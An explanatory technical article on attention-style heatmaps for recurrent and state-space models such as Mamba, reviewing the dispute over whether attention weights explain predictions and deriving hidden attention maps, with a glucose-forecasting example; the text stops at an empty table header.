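# Attention-style heatmaps of recurrent and state-space models: what they show about the use of past inputs, and how to compare them with transformer attention maps

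## How sequence models carry the past, and what "real dependency" can mean

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered series of inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a medical sensor, and computes an output at each point in the series. An attention-style heatmap is a grid that shows how heavily the computation at each point draws on each earlier point. It is named after the attention weights that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, calculate as part of their ordinary operation. Recurrent networks and state-space models do not calculate these weights. They carry earlier inputs forward in a fixed-size memory, so researchers have to derive a heatmap from other quantities. People use these derived heatmaps to argue that a model makes use of some past input, or that the data contain a "real dependency" at some delay. Whether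 a heatmap supports either conclusion depends on how the model works and on what "dependency" means.

Suppose a person with diabetes wears a continuous glucose monitor, which typically gives a reading every five minutes. A network receives each reading, along with the carbohydrate eaten and the insulin injected since the previous one. The person eats breakfast at 9:00. At noon, 36 readings later, the network forecasts their glucose for 12:30.

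### Three ways to carry the past

Each position in a sequence holds a vector, a list of numbers. A position is a token (a word or part of a word) in text and a time step in sensor data. A layer takes the vectors at all positions and returns a new vector for each. A model stacks layers, so each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the layers, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples.

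A recurrent network works through the positions in order. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with the state $h_{t-1}$, the fixed-size vector that carries whatever the network has retained so far:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ is nonlinear, so doubling an input need not double its effect, and the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Once breakfast and the insulin dose have both passed through $f$, the state no longer contains a separate share for each that we could read off.

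The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its previous output and the new input. A forget gate scales down the stored contents, an input gate scales what the new reading adds to them, and an output gate sets how much of the stored contents passes to the rest of the network. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a well-trained LSTM can hold information over several hundred steps, so it can easily do so over 36 readings.

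A linear state-space model replaces $f$ with multiplication and addition:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Here $A$ sets how fast the state's old contents decay, $B$ how the new input enters the state, and $C$ how the layer reads its output $y_t$ from the state. Earlier models of this family used the same coefficients at every step. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) measures the effect of this restriction with Selective Copying, a task in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens placed at random distances among irrelevant ones. A model with fixed coefficients can count steps, which is enough when the spacing is constant but helps little when it varies. Such a model reached 18.3% accuracy, and its counterpart with input-dependent coefficients reached 97.0%.

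That dependence on the input is what "selective" adds. In Mamba, the best-known selective state-space model, $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ are all functions of the current input, and $\Delta$ in turn sets the decay. A large $\Delta$ clears the state and writes in the current input; a small one leaves the state almost untouched. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with a single number as the state, the recurrence reduces to a gate like those of older recurrent networks:

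$$g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes a weighted sum of the input into the range from 0 to 1. If the gate stands at 0.02 for each of the 36 readings after breakfast, 48% of what breakfast wrote into the state is still there at noon. At 0.1 only 2% is left, and a single reading that pushes the gate close to 1 wipes out nearly everything. This gate depends on the current input alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on what the network computed a step earlier. With the coefficients for a given series in hand, a selective layer's recurrence is therefore still a chain of multiplications and additions.

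A transformer's attention layer has no state of this kind. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the architecture around an operation that computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The product of noon's query with breakfast's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns all the scores for noon into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at noon is the sum of the values under those weights:

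$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with that length. In a model that predicts what comes next, a mask gives every later position a weight of zero. Gu and Dao explain that attention keeps the entire context uncompressed, which takes more memory and time, while a recurrent model works from a finite state and is limited by how well that state has compressed the context.

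### Reading the grid

The softmax term in the formula is the attention map. Each row is a position that the layer is computing, and each column is an earlier position whose value enters the result, so the breakfast cell is in the noon row, 36 columns to the left of the diagonal. The mask leaves the triangle above the diagonal empty. A bright band beside the diagonal means that recent readings get most of the weight, and a bright vertical stripe means that many later positions use the same earlier one. One input produces a separate map for each attention head (a parallel copy of the operation with its own parameters) in each layer. The original transformer had six encoder layers with eight heads each, so its encoder alone produces 48 maps per sentence.

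A recurrent layer computes the state at noon from the state at 11:55, which it computed from the state at 11:50. It never computes a number for the pair "noon, breakfast". Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled Mamba's recurrence to get a grid with the same rows and columns as a transformer's attention map, and Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025), in *SSM-CGM*, adapted the idea to glucose forecasting. These maps come from an analysis of the model, whereas a transformer computes its attention map as it runs.

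### What a bright cell may mean

Suppose the breakfast cell in the noon row is bright. A reader may take it as support for any of three claims:

- (a) The layer gives this position a large coefficient.
- (b) The model's output would change if this input changed.
- (c) The process that produced the data has a dependency at this lag.

Claim (a) is about the arithmetic of one layer, claim (b) is about the whole model, and claim (c) is about the person's body. Any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

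For an example of (a) alone, suppose breakfast was a light meal whose effect on glucose ended by 11:00, and the state decays slowly. Breakfast still has a large coefficient at noon, but if the next layer multiplies the result by something close to zero, the forecast is almost the same with or without the meal. Decay can be slow even before training. With Mamba's default starting values and a step size of 0.01, the slowest-decaying part of a state retains about 70% of its contents over 36 steps.

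Condition (b) can hold alone. Suppose the person logs a glass of water with every meal but often forgets to log the food. A network trained on this diary may well learn to raise its forecast after water. Deleting the 9:00 water entry would then lower the noon forecast, although water contains no sugar. The 9:00 cell can still be dim in the displayed layer, because an earlier layer may have copied the information to the 10:00 position, where the displayed layer reads it.

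Only claim (c) holds when the model has no meal data. *Deep Multi-Output Forecasting* (2018) forecasts glucose from past glucose readings alone, because records of meals and insulin are often missing and are a burden for patients to keep. Meals still affect the patient, but the network's input has no breakfast entry to weight or alter. The 9:00 glucose reading may have a small coefficient and make no difference to the forecast, because later readings already reflect the rise.

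One of claims (b) and (c) has also held without the other in a trained forecaster. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two LSTMs on six weeks of one person's glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data. One also had a fixed step that processed the insulin and meal data in line with physiology. Their typical errors at 30 minutes were nearly identical, 21.43 mg/dL for the plain network and 21.67 for the other. The researchers then applied SHAP, which divides a forecast among the inputs by averaging how much each one changes it when the inputs are added in different orders. In the plain network, more insulin raised the forecast, although insulin lowers glucose in the body. People inject insulin when they eat, in doses almost proportional to the carbohydrate, and the network had apparently learned the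 combined effect. It also relied mainly on past glucose and very little on carbohydrate. The study covers one patient, but meals and insulin are commonly collinear in diabetes datasets. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, also urges care with importance scores in time-series models because the scores may depend on lag structure and on correlations between the inputs.

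The three claims require different evidence. Claim (a) requires only the coefficients for the input in question, which can be read from the softmax or computed from the recurrence without an experiment.

Testing claim (b) means changing the breakfast entry, rerunning the model with the same parameters, and comparing the outputs. This requires choosing a replacement entry, and some choices create a record that the person's body would be unlikely to produce, such as one that omits breakfast but keeps the glucose rise that followed it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. One version of these values breaks the correlations between inputs, and so tests the model on improbable cases, while the other preserves them. The researchers fitted a linear model of five-year mortality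 to survey data from 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. The version that breaks correlations gave body mass index no credit, but the version that preserves them gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Attributions that are "true to the model" did more to help hypothetical loan applicants lower their predicted risk of default. Attributions "true to the data" were better at recovering which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. Claim (b) is about the model, so settling it requires access to the model. A method that uses only data and predictions, like the one in *ExplainerPFN* (2026), is not enough.

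Claim (c) needs evidence about the process itself. A correlation that a model has learned can suggest a lag worth studying, but it proves little, as the water diary shows. For meals, the evidence comes from measurements on people. According to the review *Dietary Fat and Protein Intake and Their Impact on Glycemic Control*, fat in a carbohydrate meal dampens the rise in glucose over the first one to three hours and leads to high glucose afterward. *Postprandial Glycemic Control With Automated Insulin Delivery With Control‐IQ Technology* compared the first three hours after three test meals with the first six. After pizza, the median share of time above 180 mg/dL was 35.1% over three hours and 54.1% over six. After pasta, it was 0.0% and 1.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. So a dependency at three hours is real after some meals and weak after others. A forecaster's map is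 even weaker evidence when another network estimated the meal entries from the glucose curve, as in the model of Isaac and colleagues.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, and they describe a hypothetical system to show the harm. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the others, even though the heatmaps have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

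A clinician can make the same mistake with a glucose map. Knowing that meals raise glucose, the clinician expects a bright breakfast cell and will be inclined to believe a map that has one. But that expectation rests on claim (c), and faithfulness depends on (a) and (b). The reverse happened with the plain LSTM of Prendin and colleagues. Its explanation showed insulin raising glucose, which looks wrong to any doctor but seems to have been right about the network. When the researchers used the network to choose corrective insulin doses in a simulation, it recommended none, even though glucose had stayed high for hours.

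For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, even for models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Vaswani and colleagues had suggested that attention could make models more interpretable, and pointed to heads whose behaviour appeared related to sentence structure. This observation concerns how the maps look to a reader. A map can record the coefficients exactly, and so be entirely faithful to (a), but still mislead about (b).

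A heatmap gives each position one number, which makes sense as an explanation only if the positions contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in the literature but do not endorse it. The assumption fails for breakfast and insulin whenever the effect of one on the forecast depends on the size of the other.

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. For this reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. A glucose map might be reasonably faithful overnight, when the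 person neither eats nor injects insulin, but much less so in the three hours after breakfast.

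## Attention layers added to recurrent networks: the first dispute over what the weights explain

Researchers first added attention weights to recurrent networks, before the transformer existed. The first argument over whether the weights explain a prediction was about those networks.

The design comes from machine translation, where earlier networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the recurrent network's state at every source word. Their network computes a new weighted sum of those states for each word of the translation. On an English-to-French test set, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. The weights form a grid, with translated words as rows and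 source words as columns. In one grid, the bright cells run backwards through "European Economic Area" as the network writes "zone économique européenne", the order French requires.

Other researchers adapted the design to classification, where a network reads one text and returns one label, so the grid shrinks to a single row. An LSTM computes a state $h_t$ at each word. The attention layer gives each state a score $e_t$, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one, and adds up the weighted states:

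$$e_t = v^{T}\tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $v$, $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and a final layer computes the prediction from $c$. Engineers still use this design on sensor data. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) estimates the remaining life of industrial equipment from 30 cycles of readings and presents the weights as a heatmap of how much each cycle matters.

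### A weight on a state is not a weight on an input

If the glucose forecaster has an attention layer of this kind and its noon forecast puts all the weight on the 10:00 state, the heatmap has one bright cell at 10:00 and a blank one at 9:00. Breakfast then appears to play no part, even though the 10:00 state can still carry information about it. If we replace the LSTM with the single-number gate from the previous section, set to 0.1, one tenth of the 10:00 state comes from the 10:00 reading and nine tenths from older readings. The breakfast reading, 12 readings earlier, has a coefficient of 0.028.

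The same thing happens in any recurrent network. With the attention weights held fixed, a small change in input $x_j$ changes the sum $c$ by

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{t \ge j} \alpha_t \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_j}$$

The heatmap shows $\alpha_j$, which appears in only one term of the sum, but input $j$ also reaches $c$ through every later state. Many of these networks are bidirectional (BiLSTMs). In these, a second LSTM reads the sequence backwards, and the network joins the two states at each position. The sum then runs over all positions, because even the 9:00 state contains traces of the 11:55 reading.

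Bahdanau and colleagues described each recurrent state as holding information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words nearby. If that focus is strong enough, a weight on state $t$ can reasonably stand in for a weight on the words around $t$. But a classifier is trained only to predict the correct label, and nothing in that training keeps state $t$ close to word $t$. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) suggests that this may be why the weights explain so little, and proposes, among other remedies, a penalty on the distance between each state and its word's vector.

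### Attention against other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights produce different predictions. They expected both to hold if the weights explain a prediction. They trained BiLSTMs with attention for question answering, natural language inference and seven binary classification tasks, whose texts included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes.

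For the first property, they scored each word in two ways. The gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each score's ranking of the words with the attention ranking. $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words alike and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. On IMDB film reviews, $\tau$ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on just over two thirds of pairs. Across all the tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

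Noise could explain some of the low agreement between attention and the other importance scores, because most words in a review are irrelevant and their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace accept this point, but noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores. Those two agreed with each other much better than leave-one-out agreed with attention on every dataset except the sentence-inference one. When the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, $\tau$ between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. The low agreement therefore seems to arise mainly because the recurrent states mix information from different words.

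### Different weights, same prediction

For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed, shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts that change was small, even when a single word had held most of the weight.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the adversarial weights highlight "was", but the output is 0.01 with either set. For a large share of texts, the search found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. The main exception was recognising diabetes from discharge notes. When a note did indicate diabetes, a few telltale words seemed to determine the prediction, and moving weight away from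 them changed it.

Why would a shuffle matter so little? Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found the reason in the states. Take two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$. Both sum to one, so the average state $\bar h$ cancels out of the difference between their weighted sums:

$$c - c' = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \alpha'_t)(h_t - \bar h)$$

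If the states are nearly alike, this difference is close to zero whatever the weights are. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the states are using conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and their mean. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On the IMDB reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

They also trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, conicity fell to 0.08 and accuracy dropped only about one point, from 89.49% to 88.54%. In these models, shuffling the attention weights did change the predictions, and the weights agreed better with gradients, so the attention formula was not the whole problem.

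### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that the weights rank the importance of the states the attention layer combines, rather than of the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The texts were reviews and questions with five or ten possible classes.

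Removing the state with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in roughly 84 to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision, even though these networks typically spread their final attention over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think redundancy is part of the reason. If several sentences each show that a question is about sport, removing any one of them need not change the decision. In that case, even a perfect ranking of the states by importance would look weak when tested by removing one state at a time.

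They therefore removed states in ranked order, highest first, and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order, but often many more than ranking by gradients. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did. Models with no encoder, whose attention layer works directly on word vectors, changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and in these models the attention ranking was generally as good as the gradient ranking or better. This fits what Jain and Wallace found with their non-recurrent encoder.

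### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights by hand, whereas the real model computes them from the states using trained parameters. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the adversarial weights. The search also treated each text separately, and for an average IMDB review it could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people offer attention as one explanation among several, so a second explanation does not refute the first.

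In their own experiments, they first retrained each model with equal weights on all states as a control. On two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these tasks from the dispute because, if learned attention doesn't improve performance, there is little point in asking whether its weights explain the predictions.

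Next they trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences (SST). On the diabetes notes they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the adversarial weights there less surprising. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also reports very unstable attention on the diabetes data. This instability weakens Jain and Wallace's test, but it also makes the heatmap less reliable, since retraining on the same data can produce a different one.

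Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. They then used each model's attention weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, all for one setting of the adversary.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Adversary | Word model, equal weights | Word model, LSTM's weights | Word model, adversary's weights |
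|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

IMDB is the clearest case. The adversary classifies as well as the original, so a trained model can reach the same accuracy with very different weights. But the adversary's weights guide the word model worse than equal weights do, while the original's guide it well. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary itself had lost accuracy. On the anemia notes, the adversary's weights guided the word model as well as the original's did.

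The reply showed that the learned weights are not arbitrary, because they carry information about which words matter for the task. It also showed that the search over individual texts exaggerates how freely the weights can vary. But the word model is trained separately, so its success cannot establish claim (b) from the previous section, that the original LSTM relied on the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

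*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the adversary to question answering and sentence inference, but it failed to produce different attention weights on those tasks.

### Why use attention for this at all?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that both sides had overlooked a simpler option, input attribution methods such as gradients and deletion. Most of these papers aimed to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and attribution methods were built for that purpose. They usually cover the whole computation from a word's vector to the output, while an attention weight reflects one step of it, after the network has mixed information from different words. Researchers were even judging attention by its agreement with gradients, when they could have used the gradients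 themselves. Computing them takes one extra backward pass and about a line of code.

This is persuasive for claim (b). For claim (a), which concerns the coefficient inside the layer, the attention weight is still the right number, and Bastings and Filippova consider it worthwhile in itself to study what attention does in a network. They also see problems with attribution, since deleting words can create improbable inputs and scoring each word separately misses how words act together.

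### What carries over to transformers

The figures from these experiments do not carry over to transformers. They come mostly from text classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder, and in several of those the layer was close to dispensable. In a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so attention cannot be dispensable in every layer. The effect of changing the weights also depends on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal weights substantially damaged a translation network's performance, while random weights barely affected text classification. Even in translation, however, *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that most output words stayed the same when the network attended to a single source state.

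Transformers have the same mixing problem. After the first layer, the vector at position $j$ contains information from other positions, so a weight on that vector is no longer a weight on token $j$ alone. The algebra of Mohankumar and colleagues also applies, with value vectors replacing hidden states. When the value vectors are nearly alike, very different weights give nearly the same output. A transformer can also put a large weight on a position whose value vector is tiny, as happens with attention sinks.

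Recent work has moved towards intervention but has not settled the dispute. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the dispute with pushing researchers from looking at attention maps to altering attention heads and measuring the result. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the original studies mostly used encoder classifiers. It tests models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2, by shifting 16 to 24% of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) still describes faithfulness as debated and presents its attention maps only as descriptive evidence.

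### The tests that remain

Anyone with a new heatmap can reuse three tests from this dispute.

One way to test an attention map is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes the top-weighted sentences from a legal case and checks which predictions change. Deleting almost anything may have some effect, so the result should be compared with random deletions, and preferably also with a gradient ranking. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) instead compares the map with human annotations, which measures plausibility.

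An attention pattern is not necessary for a prediction if the prediction stays the same when the weights are shuffled, or if a search finds very different weights that also produce it. Measuring how similar the hidden states are helps explain the result, and retraining with several random seeds shows how much the map varies from training randomness alone. An adversarial model trained in full is stronger evidence than weights adjusted by hand for each text.

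A **uniform-weight control** retrains the model with equal attention weights. If the retrained model performs just as well, the learned weights cannot explain the original model's performance. A state-space model has no attention layer, but holding its coefficients fixed serves a similar purpose. Gu and Dao's Selective Copying experiment can be read as this kind of test. Accuracy fell sharply when the coefficients were fixed, so on that task the coefficients behind a map do affect what the model can do.

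## Computing an attention-style map for a state-space model

Once we know the coefficients that a selective state-space layer computed for a given sequence, we can write each of its outputs as a sum with one term for every input so far. The multipliers in those sums form the hidden attention map, which Ali and colleagues derived for Mamba. The algebra takes a few lines, but it is harder to decide how to account for the parts of a Mamba block outside its recurrence and how to handle the tens of thousands of maps that a full model produces for every sequence.

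### Unrolling the recurrence

The vector at each position consists of many numbers, or channels, and Mamba runs a separate recurrence on each one. In a single channel, the layer computes

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The bars mark coefficients that already include the step size: $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $\bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$. Training fixes $A$, which is negative, so $\bar A_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ afresh at every position, from all the channels there. If the state starts out empty, the first three steps are

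$$h_1 = \bar B_1 x_1$$
$$h_2 = \bar A_2 \bar B_1 x_1 + \bar B_2 x_2$$
$$h_3 = \bar A_3 \bar A_2 \bar B_1 x_1 + \bar A_3 \bar B_2 x_2 + \bar B_3 x_3$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by one more decay factor and adds a term for the new input. Reading the state with $C_i$ then gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar A_k \right) \bar B_j$$

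The number $\alpha_{ij}$ goes in row $i$ and column $j$ of the map. On the diagonal the product has no factors and equals 1. The triangle above the diagonal is empty, as in a masked attention map.

In the glucose example, the breakfast cell in the noon row combines the write coefficient $\bar B_j$ from 9:00, the read coefficient $C_i$ from noon, and 36 decay factors, one for each reading from 9:05 to noon. In a transformer, the score for the same cell depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and other positions affect the attention weight only through the softmax. In Mamba, a snack at 10:30 can directly shrink the breakfast coefficient by producing a large step size.

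The state of one channel usually holds several numbers, say $N$ of them, each with its own decay rate. They do not interact, so the entry is a sum over them:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m] \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar A_k[m] \right) \bar B_j[m]$$

One channel can combine a copy of an input that fades quickly with another copy that lasts much longer. The map's entries can be negative because the read and write coefficients can be negative, and its rows need not sum to one.

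A counting task that Ali and colleagues use in a proof shows how decay factors can make a channel discard earlier inputs. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the output at each position is the length of the current run of ones. A single channel solves this if its read and write coefficients are always 1 and its decay factor equals the current input, because every zero then clears the state. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the last row of the map is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and the output is 2. The third coefficient in that row is 1, but the third input is 0, so that position adds nothing to the output. One attention head working on single numbers cannot solve the task for strings longer than two. The proof leaves out the step size, and in the real layer a decay factor can come close to zero but never reach it.

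For computation there is a shortcut. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

$$\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \exp(\Delta_k A) = \exp\left( A \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta_k \right)$$

and the decay between two positions depends only on the total step size between them. A running total of the step sizes is enough to fill in the whole map. Anyone copying the formula from the paper should take the product form, which is equation 12 of the 2024 preprint. Further on, the preprint prints the expanded form with $A$ outside the exponential, and Ali and colleagues put it inside in the version published in 2025.

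The computation for a single row grows in proportion to the sequence length if one works backwards from position $i$ and reuses the product at each step. A full map takes more computation because its size grows with the square of the length. One day of glucose readings has 288 positions, so the map has 82,944 cells per channel, about half of them above the diagonal.

### A three-token example

This example uses a channel whose state is a single number, with $A = -1$ and $C = 1$ at every step. All three inputs are 1, the write coefficients $B$ are 1, 0 and 1, and the step sizes are 1, 3 and 0.1.

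| Position | $\Delta$ | Decay, $\exp(-\Delta)$ | $B$ | Write, $\Delta B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 1 | 0.1 |

The entry in row 3, column 1 is the write coefficient of position 1 multiplied by the decay factors of positions 2 and 3: $1 \times 0.050 \times 0.905$, or about 0.045. The full map is

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.050 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.045 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

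The input at position 1 enters the state with ten times the weight of the input at position 3, but the large step at position 2 removes 95% of that contribution. Nothing is written to the state at position 2, so its column is empty. The small step at position 3 keeps almost all of the old state and adds a little of the new input.

Running the recurrence forward gives the same answer. The state is 1 after the first input, 0.050 after the second, and $0.905 \times 0.050 + 0.1 = 0.145$ after the third, which is the sum of row 3. If $A$ were mistakenly placed outside the exponential, the entry for position 1 would be $-\exp(3.1)$, or about −22. An entry with the wrong sign and an "influence" that grows with distance both point to this mistake.

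The first test to run on any implementation is to multiply the map by the inputs and check that the result equals the layer's output. A map built from the formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ alone will fail this test on a real Mamba layer, because the layer also adds a learned multiple of the current input to its output, $y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$. To account for the $D x_t$ term, $D$ must be added to the diagonal of the map.

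### Maps that do not depend on the input

In a model with fixed coefficients, all the decay factors are the same, and the entry simplifies to

$$\alpha_{ij} = C \bar A^{\,i-j} \bar B$$

The coefficients then depend only on the distance $i - j$, so the map is constant along every diagonal and identical for every input. A breakfast eaten three hours earlier has the same coefficient whether the person then fasted, ran or ate again. Ali and colleagues prove that S4, DSS and S5, three state-space models that preceded Mamba, have fixed maps. GSS and Hyena add gates that depend on the input, but these rescale the result at each position and leave the mixing between positions fixed.

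It is therefore a mistake to present such a map as showing what the model picked out in a particular sentence. A curve of coefficient against distance contains the same information and makes the limitation obvious.

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu introduced in 2024, keeps the dependence on the input but simplifies the decay. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, write it as a single number $a_t$ shared by the whole state, where the first Mamba has a separate rate for each number in the state. The decay then comes out of the sum:

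$$\alpha_{ij} = \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k \right) \left( C_i \cdot \bar B_j \right)$$

The second factor is the product of a query, $C_i$, and a key, $\bar B_j$, as in a transformer before the softmax. Attention without a softmax is called linear attention. A transformer's mask contains only zeros and ones, but this one contains the decay products below the diagonal. Mamba-2 is therefore a masked linear attention layer, as Dao and Gu noted. It also groups channels into heads, and all channels in a head share one map, so there are far fewer maps to draw.

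### Adding the rest of the block

The recurrence is only the middle of a Mamba block. Before it, a short convolution replaces the value at each position with a weighted sum of that value and the few before it, and an activation function called SiLU bends the result. After it, a gate multiplies the output at each position by a number that depends on the input there. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, combine all of these into one map per channel:

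$$H = W \alpha Z M$$

From right to left, the first matrix is $M$, which represents the convolution and has a shifted copy of the filter in each row. The second is $Z$, which represents the activation. SiLU multiplies a number $u$ by $\sigma(u)$, which lies between 0 and 1, so for a known input the activation scales each position by a fixed factor, and $Z$ has these factors on its diagonal. The recurrence map $\alpha$ is next, followed by $W$, which has the gate values on its diagonal.

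The three-token example can be extended with a gate and a convolution that averages each position with the one before it. The convolution comes before the recurrence and has no activation, the recurrence's coefficients stay the same, and the gate at position 3 is 0.2. Row 3 of $\alpha$ was (0.045, 0, 0.1). It becomes (0.023, 0.05, 0.05) after the convolution and (0.005, 0.01, 0.01) after the gate. Position 2 had a coefficient of 0 in the recurrence map but now has the same coefficient as position 3, because the convolution mixed its value into position 3 before the recurrence. The gate divides every coefficient in the row by five, so its effect would not be visible in a display that rescales each row separately.

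Mamba-2 needs one more matrix because it divides the gated output by a measure of its spread. Zimerman and colleagues compute this divisor for the given input and put its inverse on the diagonal of the extra matrix. They ignore biases, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. They also leave out the linear layers at the start and end of the block, because these mix channels but not positions.

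To find out how much each part of the map's formula matters, they removed parts from the formula and left the model itself unchanged. The model was a small Vision Mamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as a sequence of patches. They compared its heatmaps with outlines of the object in each picture using mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where heatmap and object overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

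| Parts included in the map | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
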